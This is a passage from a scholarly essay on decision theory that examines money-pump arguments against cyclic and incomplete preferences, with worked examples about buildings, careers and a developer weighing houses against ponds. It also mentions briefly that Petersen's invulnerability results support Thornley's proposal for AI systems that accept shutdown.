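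The agent could refuse Cheap at the third offer while still preferring it to Pond. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a preference between final outcomes already reflects everything the agent cares about. A defender could reply that the plan has served the agent well, since without it the agent would have stopped at Full. Gustafsson answers that Full is no longer available, so the agent is now choosing between Pond and Cheap, and it prefers Cheap.

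McClennen's original answer was that adopting the plan changes the preference. As Rabinowicz explains it, an agent that starts out preferring Cheap to Pond would regard Pond as the only one of the two worth choosing by the time it had made the first two swaps. It would then be acting on its current preference. But it would have avoided the loss by changing its preferences, which would no longer be cyclic, at least while the plan lasted. Gustafsson says that defeating money pumps in this way is a victory for money-pump arguments.

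McClennen later suggested two other possibilities. Adopting a plan might make the agent unable to depart from it, or the agent might have a second-order preference for being steadfast that outweighs its preference for Cheap. Gustafsson objects that an agent that can bind itself to a plan has an option that the original problem didn't include, and the trader could choose a problem without that option. He adds that if the agent cares about steadfastness, its overall preferences should already reflect that. McClennen thought the right account would probably combine all three ideas, but admitted in 1997 that he had not yet worked out one that fully satisfied him.

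Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. He thinks people can influence their later decisions by making commitments, that some do it better than others, and that the ability is worth having. But he denies that rationality requires it, because a decision's rationality depends on what the agent believes and values at the time. He recommends that an agent consider only the plans it expects to carry out. If the agent in the building example knows it would give in when offered Cheap, it should not count stopping at Pond among its options.

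Gustafsson's objection gives a good reason to doubt that resolute agents with cyclic preferences are fully rational, but it doesn't show that they would lose money. An agent that refuses Cheap while preferring it may be making a mistake, but the trader gets nothing more from the agent as a result.

### Agents without memory

Critics often complain that these arguments assume an agent with no memory. *A confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, lists as one of the money pump's assumptions that past trades don't affect the agent's current preferences. Someone who knows that a trader is trying to lead them in a circle might refuse the last trade.

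Suppose the agent follows a rule of never going back to a plan it has given up. In the first series of swaps, it trades Cheap for Full and Full for Pond, then refuses to trade Pond for Cheap because it started with Cheap, so it ends up with Pond. If it had started with Full, it would have ended up with Cheap, and if it had started with Pond, it would have ended up with Full. The rule stops the basic pump, but whether the pond survives depends, again, on where the agent starts.

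Under the disputed assumption, the agent may remember every offer, but what it should choose must not depend on parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach. If the agent cares about its history, Gustafsson would include that history in the descriptions of the outcomes. At the third offer, the agent would then choose between "Pond" and "Cheap, having paid to go in a circle", and it might prefer the first without contradicting its preference for Cheap over Pond.

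However, if an agent could describe outcomes as finely as it liked, any series of choices could count as consistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever an agent is rationally required to be indifferent between them. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. Once the agent can no longer have Cheap for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a failed project.

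Gustafsson does allow history to matter in some cases. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them directly. Once the coin has come up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson accepts this as rational because a treat given fairly is a different outcome from a treat given unfairly. The disagreement is thus partly about which features of the past a person may reasonably care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory. Someone who thinks it reasonable to mind being exploited can reject the restriction without making a logical error.

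Memory is less useful against the upfront pump, where the agent loses its money at the first choice, before it has any trades to remember. To refuse the first offer and keep Cheap, the agent must be confident that it will also refuse the next two.

### What money pumps can and can't establish

Even if rational agents must not have cyclic preferences, they may be able to avoid loss without having consistent ones. In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and showed that behaviour can meet the definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. The same behaviour can also meet a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which concerns taking opportunities to gain. They had to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to derive that an agent's choices fit a complete, transitive ranking and obey the sure-thing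 principle, a close relative of Independence.

Cubitt and Sugden also suggested a rule similar to one the philosopher Arif Ahmed later defended as "self-regulation". Roughly, an agent should avoid any choice that could lead to an outcome it would never have picked from the full list of outcomes. In the upfront pump, it would never pick "Cheap, 0.1 poorer" from a list that included Cheap at no charge, so it refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies, and that refusing is irrational for an agent that would go on to take Pond. Ahmed answers that the agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson rightly calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it is highly relevant to whether a trader can make the agent change them. Gustafsson also describes a more elaborate pump, built from gambles, that he believes would catch self-regulating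 agents too.

In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) notes that the long-standing objections to money pumps all describe ways to avoid exploitation without resolving the irrationality behind it. He argues that similar objections apply to a newer version of the pump in which all the trades happen at once.

Rabinowicz goes further and doubts that exploitability proves irrationality. He imagines a couple who share their assets but make decisions separately. In the building example, the wife ranks Full above Cheap and Cheap above Pond, while the husband prefers Pond to Full. A trader can get the wife to swap Cheap for Full, the husband to swap Full for Pond, and the wife to swap Pond for Cheap, collecting a fee each time, even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences. The couple could stop losing money by agreeing to decide together, without either of them changing their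 preferences among the plans.

The comparison is imperfect because the couple lose money by disagreeing, whereas an agent with stable cyclic preferences wants the same things at every stage. Gustafsson argues that the stages of such an agent should therefore have no trouble coordinating, and that if they fail, the fault lies in the preferences.

### How the choice of plan decides which preference gives way

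A resolute agent with cyclic preferences still has to choose a plan. For each outcome, there is another that it prefers, so a rule against choosing any such outcome would forbid them all. Gustafsson considers a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose an option unless some alternative beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rule excludes paying to end up back at Cheap, because Cheap without the fees beats that option and everything it beats. The rule permits keeping Cheap, building Full and building Pond, each of which goes against exactly one of the agent's preferences.

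| Plan | What it refuses in the first series of swaps | What it refuses in the upfront pump, against its preference | Preference it overrides | Fate of the pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Cheap | Full | Full, at the third offer | Full ≻ Cheap | Destroyed |
| Build Full | Pond | Pond, at the second offer | Pond ≻ Full | Destroyed |
| Build Pond | Cheap | Paying to keep Cheap, at the first offer | Cheap ≻ Pond | Spared |

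All three plans protect the agent from the trader, so the threat of loss gives it no reason to prefer one plan to another. Rabinowicz distinguishes "benign" cycles, in which at least one option is worth choosing from the whole set, from "vicious" ones, in which none is. McClennen assumes that every cycle is benign. Even in a benign cycle, the agent's pairwise preferences need not determine what it should choose from the whole set.

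The reasons behind an agent's preferences sometimes determine how to resolve a cycle. Rabinowicz discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. Each extra crossing saves a little time and does no visible damage, so one more always seems better, yet an untouched lawn is better than a ruined one. He suggests that the right choice from the whole series might be to stop just before the damage outweighs the time saved. That point depends on how much the time and grass are worth, which can't be worked out from the cycle alone.

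The three plans match the three repairs of the cycle. Planning to build Pond has the same result as reversing Cheap ≻ Pond, and someone who saw only the finished building couldn't tell which the agent had done. But an agent that followed the plan still prefers Cheap to Pond. The next time it chooses between just those two, with no plan in force, it will choose Cheap and destroy the pond. In another series of trades, it could adopt a different plan and override a different preference.

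A sophisticated agent may leave its strongest preference unsatisfied rather than its weakest. Starting from Cheap, it stops at Full and declines the swap to Pond, even though Pond over Full is by far its strongest preference. It declines because it foresees that it would later give up Pond for Cheap, which it only narrowly prefers.

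## Is having no preference between two options a defect?

An agent with cyclic preferences can keep its money only by refusing something it prefers. An agent with preferential gaps may be able to keep its money without doing that. Whether it should fill its gaps anyway depends partly on what a gap is.

### Two careers

Suppose a graduate can become a musician on $60,000 a year or a lawyer on $90,000, and after thinking hard about both lives, she prefers neither. Raising the musician's salary to $61,000 doesn't change this, although she would rather be a musician on $61,000 than on $60,000. So she doesn't regard the original two options as equally good. If she did, the extra $1,000 would make her prefer music.

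In the small-improvement argument, a person has no preference between a career in law and one in music. She prefers a better-paid version of the music career to the original, but she does not prefer it to law. If she were indifferent between the original careers, Transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid music career to law. So if her preferences are transitive, she was never indifferent between the original two.

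Philosophers disagree about what takes the place of indifference. Joseph Raz held that such options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Her argument starts with an easy comparison between a brilliant career in music and a dismal one in law. She then imagines improving the law career in small steps until it is just as distinguished. She doubts that one small step could make two comparable careers incomparable, so she concludes that they remain comparable. Since neither is better at the end and they aren't equal, she argues that some other relation must hold between them.

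John Broome's explanation is vagueness. Just as it is neither true nor false that some men are bald, it may be neither true nor false, at some range of salaries, that the music career is better. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses the parallel distinction for preferences. Someone choosing between law and the clarinet may have incomplete preferences, meaning that they definitely don't rank the two, or indeterminate preferences, meaning that there is no definite fact about whether they do.

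Another possibility is that the graduate has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. An extra $1,000 might leave her unsure because it is tiny compared with her uncertainty about which life would suit her. This must explain many real cases, but not all of them. Someone who maximizes expected utility can be very unsure how two careers will turn out and still choose by her best estimate. If her estimates were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to one career would make her prefer it.

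Incomparability and parity both violate Completeness, since both mean that neither career is at least as preferred as the other. Ignorance doesn't violate it, and if the preference is vague, there may be no definite answer about whether it is violated.

Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza objected to the small-improvement argument in 2010. They accepted that there may be reasons to believe each of its premises, but argued that these reasons conflict, so they don't support all the premises together. If they are right, the argument fails to show that a rational person can have gaps, but that isn't a reason to think gaps are irrational.

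Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, treat the argument as one of three related ones and work out the conditions under which each reveals incompleteness. They conclude that none need threaten the possibility of rational choice, and that a threat arguably arises only if the person's preferences are complete. The graduate's case suggests why. If she were indifferent between law and music at either salary, she would violate Transitivity, because she isn't indifferent between the two salaries. If she has gaps instead, this conflict doesn't arise.

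### Having to choose

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports an old defence of Completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". The graduate will take one job or the other, but taking the law job once is compatible with preferring it, being indifferent or having a gap. We could distinguish indifference from a gap only by changing the pay, as in the small-improvement argument.

Several founders of the field also doubted the Completeness axiom. Leonard Savage discussed how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". Robert Aumann called Completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, in a passage quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023).

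Gustafsson points out that Completeness needn't require an opinion about every pair of options, so the fact that nobody has that many opinions isn't enough to reject it. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add any two numbers one types in without storing every sum. On this view, someone who has never thought about law and music doesn't yet have a gap in her preferences, but the graduate does, because she has compared them and still has no ranking.

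### The money pump for gaps

The simplest money pump against gaps, which Chang suggested in 1997, takes two steps. The graduate holds an offer to be a musician on $61,000. A trader lets her swap it for the law job, and then swap the law job for music at $60,000. She knows about both offers from the start. Her preferences don't rule out either swap, because she doesn't prefer music at $61,000 to law, or law to music at $60,000. If she makes both swaps, she gives up $1,000 a year for nothing.

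The trader can't rely on this, because she could just as well refuse each swap. If she stops after the first, the trader has only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. He thinks it still shows that something has gone wrong, since making both swaps is irrational and a series of choices can't be irrational unless some choice or attitude in it is.

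If her preferences aren't at fault, one of the swaps must be. He thinks it can't be the second, because by then music at $61,000 is no longer available and she doesn't prefer either of the two remaining jobs to the other. So the mistake must be the first swap, which is also the one she would regret. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will do later, so the first swap is irrational even if she would have stopped at law. His resulting rule of precaution is, roughly, that she shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and can't leave her with anything she prefers to it.

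A graduate who follows this rule never makes the first swap, so the simple pump fails. But Gustafsson uses the same rule to build a pump that forces the graduate to lose. She again starts with music at $61,000.

```
Offer 1: take a pay cut of $500 and end the offers
├── accept: music at $60,500
└── refuse: Offer 2: take a pay cut of $1,000 and end the offers
            ├── accept: music at $60,000
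            └── refuse: Offer 3: swap music for law
                        ├── accept: law at $90,000
                        └── refuse: Offer 4: swap music for law on lower pay
                                    ├── accept: law at $89,000
                                    └── refuse: music at $61,000
```

Suppose she has no preference between law and music at any of these salaries. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

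- At the fourth offer, she might take law at $89,000 or keep music at $61,000.
- At the third, refusing law at $90,000 might therefore leave her with law at $89,000, and can't lead to anything she prefers to law at $90,000. By the rule of precaution, she accepts.
- At the second, she is therefore choosing between music at $60,000 and law at $90,000, and might take either.
- At the first, refusing might therefore leave her with music at $60,000, and can't lead to anything she prefers to music at $60,500. By the same rule, she accepts.

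She ends up $500 a year worse off in a job she could have kept on full pay by refusing every offer. As with the upfront pump for cycles, Gustafsson has a version of the argument that doesn't assume she would stay rational after making a mistake. He does have to assume that her gap is symmetrical, meaning that if she still has no preference between the jobs after a small pay cut in music, she would also have none after some small pay cut in law.

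### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes a simple policy under which the agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. In the two-step pump, once the graduate has given up music at $61,000 for law, she won't take music at $60,000, so she stays in law. In the longer pump, having refused music at $60,500, she won't accept it at $60,000 at the second offer. If she then refuses law at $90,000, she won't take it at $89,000 either. She ends up with law at $90,000 or music at $61,000, and she doesn't prefer anything else on offer to either of them.

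The policy never makes her act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her later choices. To see why, suppose she has turned down option R and now has to choose between X and Y. She prefers R to X, so the policy forbids X and she must take Y. This would go against a strict preference only if she preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer R to Y. Both remaining options would be worse than R by her own preferences, and with foresight she would not have turned R down.

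An agent with cyclic preferences can't protect itself this easily. To keep Cheap for free in the upfront pump, the agent in the building example has to refuse Full while preferring it, and McClennen struggled to explain why a rational agent would do that. The graduate never has to refuse anything she prefers to what she keeps, so her choices meet Rabinowicz's standard for rational action, which depends only on what an agent believes and values at the time.

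Gustafsson anticipates the reply that someone who is certain how she will break a tie needs no precaution. He answers that his argument assumes nothing about what she expects to do, so it applies to her as well. He thinks the reply would succeed only if it were irrational for her to break her tie-breaking rule when the time came, and that would make the rationality of her choice depend on options that are no longer open.

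But she doesn't need to claim that breaking the rule would be irrational. Law and music at $60,000 can both be permissible at the second step, as Gustafsson says they are, while she reliably takes law and knows that she will. His principle only concerns which choices are irrational, so she can pick between permissible ones however she likes, including by remembering what she gave up. If the first swap is still irrational, she must guard against a choice she is certain she won't make, and in the longer pump she must give up $500 a year to do so, which is hard to accept. If she denies that the first swap is irrational, she probably has to say that making both swaps would be irrational even though neither is irrational alone. Gustafsson objects that a ban on a whole series couldn't guide anyone, because people make their choices one at a time. The policy seems to provide that guidance, since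 it specifies which job to take at the second step.

Other rules for agents with gaps do worse. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents* that an agent with gaps will follow dominated strategies, and that an agent that avoids them must maximise utility. Thornley replied that they had considered only one rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that is a loss under at least one of its utility functions. Suppose the graduate has a music job paying $60,000 and can swap it for law, then swap law for a music job paying $61,000. Under that rule she refuses the first swap because law is worse under one of her utility functions, so she never gets the extra $1,000.

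Thornley's policy doesn't by itself prevent this loss. It allows her to keep music at $60,000, because she hasn't already turned down anything better. To benefit from the raise or the law job, she has to compare whole plans before she starts.

### What Petersen proved

Sami Petersen combined both ideas in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which he wrote in the summer of 2023 to support a proposal by Thornley for AI systems that are willing to shut down when someone presses a button. The proposal relies on preferential gaps, so it would face a serious problem if gaps kept a system from pursuing its goals sensibly.

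Under Petersen's rule, the agent first discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it regards as equally good as a discarded one. Among the rest, it avoids any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. It may then follow any plan that is left. In the example with the raise, keeping music at $60,000 is worse than swapping twice, so the graduate discards that plan and aims for law or for music at $61,000. In the two-step pump, she discards the plan of making both swaps, and after the first swap the backward-looking part of the rule prevents her from making the second.

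He calls an agent invulnerable if it meets two conditions: its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would allow it to. The first condition is easy to meet when the agent knows the outcomes of its choices. If its preferences meet Suzumura's condition, under which no cycle of "at least as preferred" comparisons contains a strict one, they can't force it into a sure loss even if it is myopic. The second condition is harder to meet, and the agent needs the rule to do so.

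Petersen shows that the rule is enough for agents that make decisions in different ways. An agent that re-plans at every step avoids dominated plans when it knows the outcomes, and also under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses a form of backward induction, working through each possible way of breaking a tie, doesn't need that restriction. But without the backward-looking part of the rule, that agent can still miss a gain or incur a loss. Resolute agents are the easiest case, because they never depart from a plan that was acceptable when they made it.

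The main assumptions are that the agent's preferences satisfy Suzumura's condition and stay stable, that it has precise degrees of belief, and that the set of possible choices is finite and known to it. Under these assumptions, the result settles a mathematical question that the forum debate had left open, by showing that gaps don't force an agent into dominated strategies. But the theorems give only sufficient conditions. An agent with gaps may well lose money if it follows a different rule, and the proofs don't imply that a capable system would adopt the rule they cover.

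### Complete preferences in disguise?

A common objection to Thornley's policy is that following it amounts to forming the missing preference. After the first swap, the graduate will always choose law over music at $60,000, and anyone watching would say that she prefers law. Thornley accepts the objection if preferring an option just means reliably choosing it. He suggests that a preference might require more, such as taking every opportunity to shift probability from the other option to the preferred one.

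One critic replied that this allows a money pump that uses lotteries. After the first swap, the trader could offer the graduate two gambles between law and music at $60,000. If she doesn't care which job is likelier, she might pick the gamble that will probably leave her with music. She had turned down music at $61,000. If she prefers that to the gamble, the policy already forbids the gamble. If she doesn't, she has taken a risk she had no objection to, and ending up with the lower salary is bad luck rather than a mistake.

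Her behaviour over several occasions also differs from that of someone with complete preferences. A person with complete preferences who sometimes picks music at $60,000 over law and sometimes law over music must be indifferent between them, and so would always pick music at $61,000 over law. The graduate, starting afresh each time, might still pick law over music at $61,000. Another participant in the debate proposed describing such an agent as picking a utility function at random before each series of choices and keeping it until the series ends. Her choices within each series then fit a complete ranking, even though no single ranking fits her choices across every series.

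It therefore matters where one series ends and the next begins. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that an agent following Petersen's rule picks its plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent does from what its preferences permit. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but its preferences would equally have permitted it to go to the water.

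Both of them have a point. Someone who has to live with a particular agent may care more about the plan it has adopted than about the plans it could have adopted. But if the agent could have adopted any of several plans without loss, the threat of loss didn't determine the ranking that its later behaviour seems to reveal. Petersen has separate results on how far an agent's options narrow over a long run of choices it can't foresee.

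### Objections that need no trader

A more serious challenge to gaps comes from lotteries and doesn't depend on anyone losing money. In Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, a consumer has gaps over trades between two goods, say apples and oranges. She has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and giving up two apples for four oranges. A fair coin will decide which trade she makes. On average she gains an apple and an orange, so if several linear utility functions each represent one way of weighing the goods, they all favour the coin toss. But the toss will leave her with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

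Lederman calls the principle behind this last thought Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. He proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. The conflict doesn't arise with complete preferences, because the principle then reduces to an ordinary dominance rule that nearly everyone accepts.

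In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears extend the argument against incompleteness to claims about which outcomes are better, for a person or overall. Their second principle is that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Suppose that law and music are incomparable for each of two sisters, and a coin toss will decide their careers.

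| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Both musicians at $61,000 | Both lawyers |
| Lottery 2 | Elder a musician at $60,000, younger a lawyer | Elder a lawyer, younger a musician at $60,000 |

Each sister has the same chance of law in both lotteries and a better-paid music career in the first, so the first lottery is better by the second principle. But no outcome of the first is better than any outcome of the second, where one sister is a musician and the other a lawyer. If both are musicians, one is $1,000 better off than she would have been, but the other has music instead of law, and the two careers are incomparable. If both are lawyers, one has the same career and the other has law instead of music. By Negative Dominance, then, the first lottery is not better.

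Someone who believes in gaps therefore has to give up an attractive principle. The most likely one is Negative Dominance, since the usual way of representing incomplete preferences, with a set of utility functions, already violates it. Petersen's agents probably violate it too, because he represents their preferences under uncertainty in a similar way. Giving up the principle is a real theoretical drawback, but it doesn't amount to a sure loss. The consumer who accepts the coin toss gets a trade she has no objection to, and she hasn't lost anything she could have kept for free.

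An agent therefore has much less reason to fill gaps in its preferences than to break a cycle. An agent with a cycle has to lose money, act against a strict preference or change its preferences. An agent with gaps can avoid the loss if it has foresight and remembers what it has turned down. If it lacks either, or accepts Gustafsson's rule of precaution, it has some reason to fill the gaps, but no reason to fill them in any particular way. The graduate would be safe from both pumps whether she ranked law above music at every salary on offer or below it at every salary.

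## Can missing preferences be filled in without losing small concerns?

The graduate could fill the gap between law and music by preferring either one, without giving up a strict preference. An agent that cares a little about ponds can fill its gaps in the same way. If it keeps its strict preferences, it usually can't drop the concern altogether, but it can still make the concern arbitrarily weak.

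### Several utility functions at once

Suppose a developer compares plans for a site by how many houses they provide and whether they include a pond.

| Plan | Houses | Ponds |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 9 | 1 |
| Z | 10 | 1 |

She prefers Z to X because it adds a pond without losing any houses, and Z to Y because it adds a house without losing any ponds. She doesn't rank X against Y, and doesn't regard them as equally good. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score X above, below or level with Y. Two functions can represent them together if one counts houses and the other counts ponds. She regards one plan as at least as good as another exactly when both functions score it at least as high, and she strictly prefers it when at least one also scores it higher. For lotteries, the functions use the average number of houses or ponds. *Expected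 multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such a set of functions either as unanimity among several complete rankings or as a decision maker who is really several agents, each with a utility function.

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that doesn't assume Completeness. Aumann looked for a single function that gives one option a higher score than another whenever the agent prefers the first. Because such a function gives every option a number, it can't show where the gaps in the agent's preferences are, but it provides a way to fill them. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the 1962 theorems, which was false as first stated but holds when finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as they do for the developer.

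In 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries exactly, including the gaps, if the preferences satisfy Transitivity, Independence and a continuity condition. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) studied the same question in a more abstract setting and found that a weaker continuity condition is enough when the number of prizes is finite, but not when it is infinite.

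A completion fills the gaps in an agent's preferences while keeping every strict preference. The developer can't get one by picking one of her two functions and ignoring the other, because each function alone loses a strict preference. Counting only houses ties X with Z, and counting only ponds ties Y with Z. McCarthy and colleagues prove that when the list of outcomes is finite, there is always a representing set in which every function respects all the agent's strict preferences. Any function from that set would be a completion. When the range of outcomes is infinite and large enough, there may be no such function.

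### How much is a pond worth?

The developer could combine her two functions into one, U = houses + w × ponds, where w is the number of houses she would give up for a pond.

| w | U(X) | U(Y) | U(Z) | Choice between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | X |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10.1 | X |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 | Either |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Y |

Any positive w, however small, preserves her preference for Z over X. Setting w to 0 ties Z and X, so it isn't a completion of her preferences, even though it leads to the same choice between X and Y as setting w to 0.1.

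The developer's existing preferences could set a higher minimum. Suppose she also prefers Y to a coin toss between X and a plan with nine houses and no pond. The coin toss provides 9.5 houses on average and Y scores 9 + w, so w must be above 0.5. But this minimum comes from a preference that already weighs the pond against houses. If she has only preferred ponds when they didn't reduce the number of houses, her preferences don't set this higher minimum.

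The completion has to be a weighted sum because of a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. It concerns a planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group, where the planner and every member maximise expected utility. If the planner is indifferent whenever all the members are, the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) includes a self-contained proof, which uses lotteries that every member regards as equally good.

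The same reasoning works for the developer if her two functions take the place of the members. An even chance of Z or of nine houses without a pond gives 9.5 houses and half a pond on average. So does an even chance of X or Y. She is indifferent between these lotteries, and a completion has to keep that indifference, which means that

U(Z) + U(nine houses, no pond) = U(X) + U(Y).

Rearranging gives U(Z) − U(X) = U(Y) − U(nine houses, no pond). A pond therefore adds the same amount, w, to a plan with ten houses as to a plan with nine.

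How small w can be depends on how much of her original ranking the new one keeps.

| What the new ranking keeps | Possible values of w |
|---|---|
| Every indifference | Any number, including negative ones |
| Every "at least as good as" comparison | Zero or more |
| Those comparisons and every strict preference | More than zero |

Economists call the three conditions Pareto indifference, Semistrong Pareto and Strong Pareto. To show from Harsanyi's theorem that a small concern must still count, one has to assume Strong Pareto, because Semistrong Pareto allows a ranking that ignores ponds.

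The guarantee also depends on which options exist. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states the theorem assuming that there is a social state for every possible combination of individual utilities. If X and Y were the only plans, the developer would have no strict preferences to keep and could rank X first. She could represent that ranking by counting only houses, which scores the plans 10 and 9, or by 2 × houses + ponds, which scores them 20 and 19. Both functions rank all lotteries between the two plans identically, but the first gives ponds a weight of 0 and the second gives them a weight of 1. The weight is meaningful only if ponds and houses can vary separately.

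For societies, a further premise can settle the weights. *Measure of Morality* adds that the social ranking should be impartial, meaning it doesn't matter which person has which level of utility. With this premise, everyone counts equally after suitable rescaling. Impartiality is reasonable when the utilities belong to people, but it gives the developer no reason to treat one pond as equal to one house.

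Small weights are also easy to lose in an approximation. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows the planner to go against a unanimous ranking by up to a fixed amount, and proves that the planner's utility function stays within half that amount of a weighted sum with no negative weights. With a tolerance of 0.05, the developer could use U = houses − 0.05 × ponds on plans with at most one pond. She would prefer X to Z, and would slightly prefer to destroy a pond even when sparing it wouldn't reduce the number of houses. This utility function describes her overall preferences very accurately, but it reverses her concern for ponds.

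She might also leave the gap open. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers groups whose members have gaps in their preferences. Under rules that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon characterised in 2015, a group can have fewer gaps than its members, even when the members all have the same gaps. For example, a planning committee could declare that a pond isn't worth a house when no member had a view on the question. The 2026 paper treats this as a defect and proposes a stronger condition, under which a group whose members all have the same gaps must have those gaps too.

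### Ponds as a tie-breaker

The developer can also fill the gaps in her preferences without giving ponds any numerical weight. She could choose the plan with more houses on average and use ponds only to break ties. This is called a lexical ranking, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It puts Z first, X second and Y third, so it keeps both of her strict preferences. It is complete and transitive, and satisfies Independence.

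Her ranking violates Continuity. Since she ranks Z above X and X above Y, Continuity requires some lottery between Z and Y to be better than X. A 99.9% chance of Z with a 0.1% chance of Y gives 9.999 houses on average. X gives 10, so she prefers X, although the lottery is certain to include a pond. Raising the chance of Z doesn't change her preference, because the average stays below 10 as long as there is any chance of Y.

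For the same reason, no value of w represents this ranking. With any w above 0, she would accept a small enough risk of losing a house in return for a pond, and with w at 0 she would be indifferent between X and Z. A larger set of ordinary utility functions wouldn't help either, since McCarthy and colleagues show that preferences represented in that way must satisfy a continuity condition that lexical rankings break. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for the standard way of combining several attributes into one utility. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) proves a representation theorem for some preferences of this kind, using a scale on which one difference can be infinitely larger than another.

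The developer's original preferences satisfied that continuity condition, and she violated it only when she filled in her missing preferences. Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees a complete and transitive ranking that keeps her strict preferences, but it doesn't guarantee one that a utility function can represent. Anyone arguing that she must avoid lexical rankings therefore has to defend Continuity separately, and Gustafsson claims only "almost a money-pump argument" for that axiom.

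A developer who uses ponds only to break ties between plans with the same average number of houses still cares about ponds, but in every other choice she behaves exactly like a developer who doesn't. She could instead put ponds first and use houses as the tie-breaker. That ranking keeps the same strict preferences, but she would then give up any number of houses for a slightly better chance of a pond.

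### Committing to fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by those preferences if it commits in advance to trades that fill the gaps. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and switch toppings only when both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

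This could leave one friend worse off if one switch comes up more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the agreement random. Each friend gives up his veto with some probability, and the friends choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

To make this gain, an agent needs what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences, which means it prefers one option to another but has no ranking of either against a third. X, Y and Z don't fit this pattern because the developer ranks Z above both of the others, and a function that ties X with Y would lead to acceptable choices among the three. But suppose she can also build eight houses and a pond. She prefers Y to that plan and can't rank either of them against X. A function that treated both missing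 rankings as ties would also have to tie Y with the eight-house plan, even though she prefers Y.

Suppose the developer is a firm with two partners. One cares only about houses, the other only about ponds, and either can veto a change. At half its sites, the firm has a plan for eight houses and a pond but can switch to X. At the other half, it has X but can switch to Y. Without an agreement, the pond partner vetoes the first switch and the house partner vetoes the second.

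| Policy | Average houses per site | Average ponds per site | Values of w that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both switches | 9 | 0.5 | None |
| Always build ten houses | 10 | 0 | Below 1 |
| Accept both switches | 9.5 | 0.5 | Between 1 and 2 |
| Accept the first half the time and the second always | 9 | 0.75 | Exactly 2 |
| Always build a pond | 8.5 | 1 | Above 2 |

If the partners accept both switches, they get more houses and the same number of ponds as they would without an agreement. If they accept the first switch only half the time, they get more ponds and the same number of houses. Both partners gain from any agreement between these two. Wentworth and Lorell describe the choice among such agreements as a bargaining problem, and their argument doesn't determine which one the partners choose.

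This bargain protects the ponds because the pond partner can veto any agreement, and without one the firm would still build some ponds. That partner would never agree to build ten houses everywhere, because the average would fall from half a pond to none. Completing the firm's preferences wouldn't by itself protect the ponds, since a pond weight of 0.1 would also complete those preferences, and the firm would then build no ponds.

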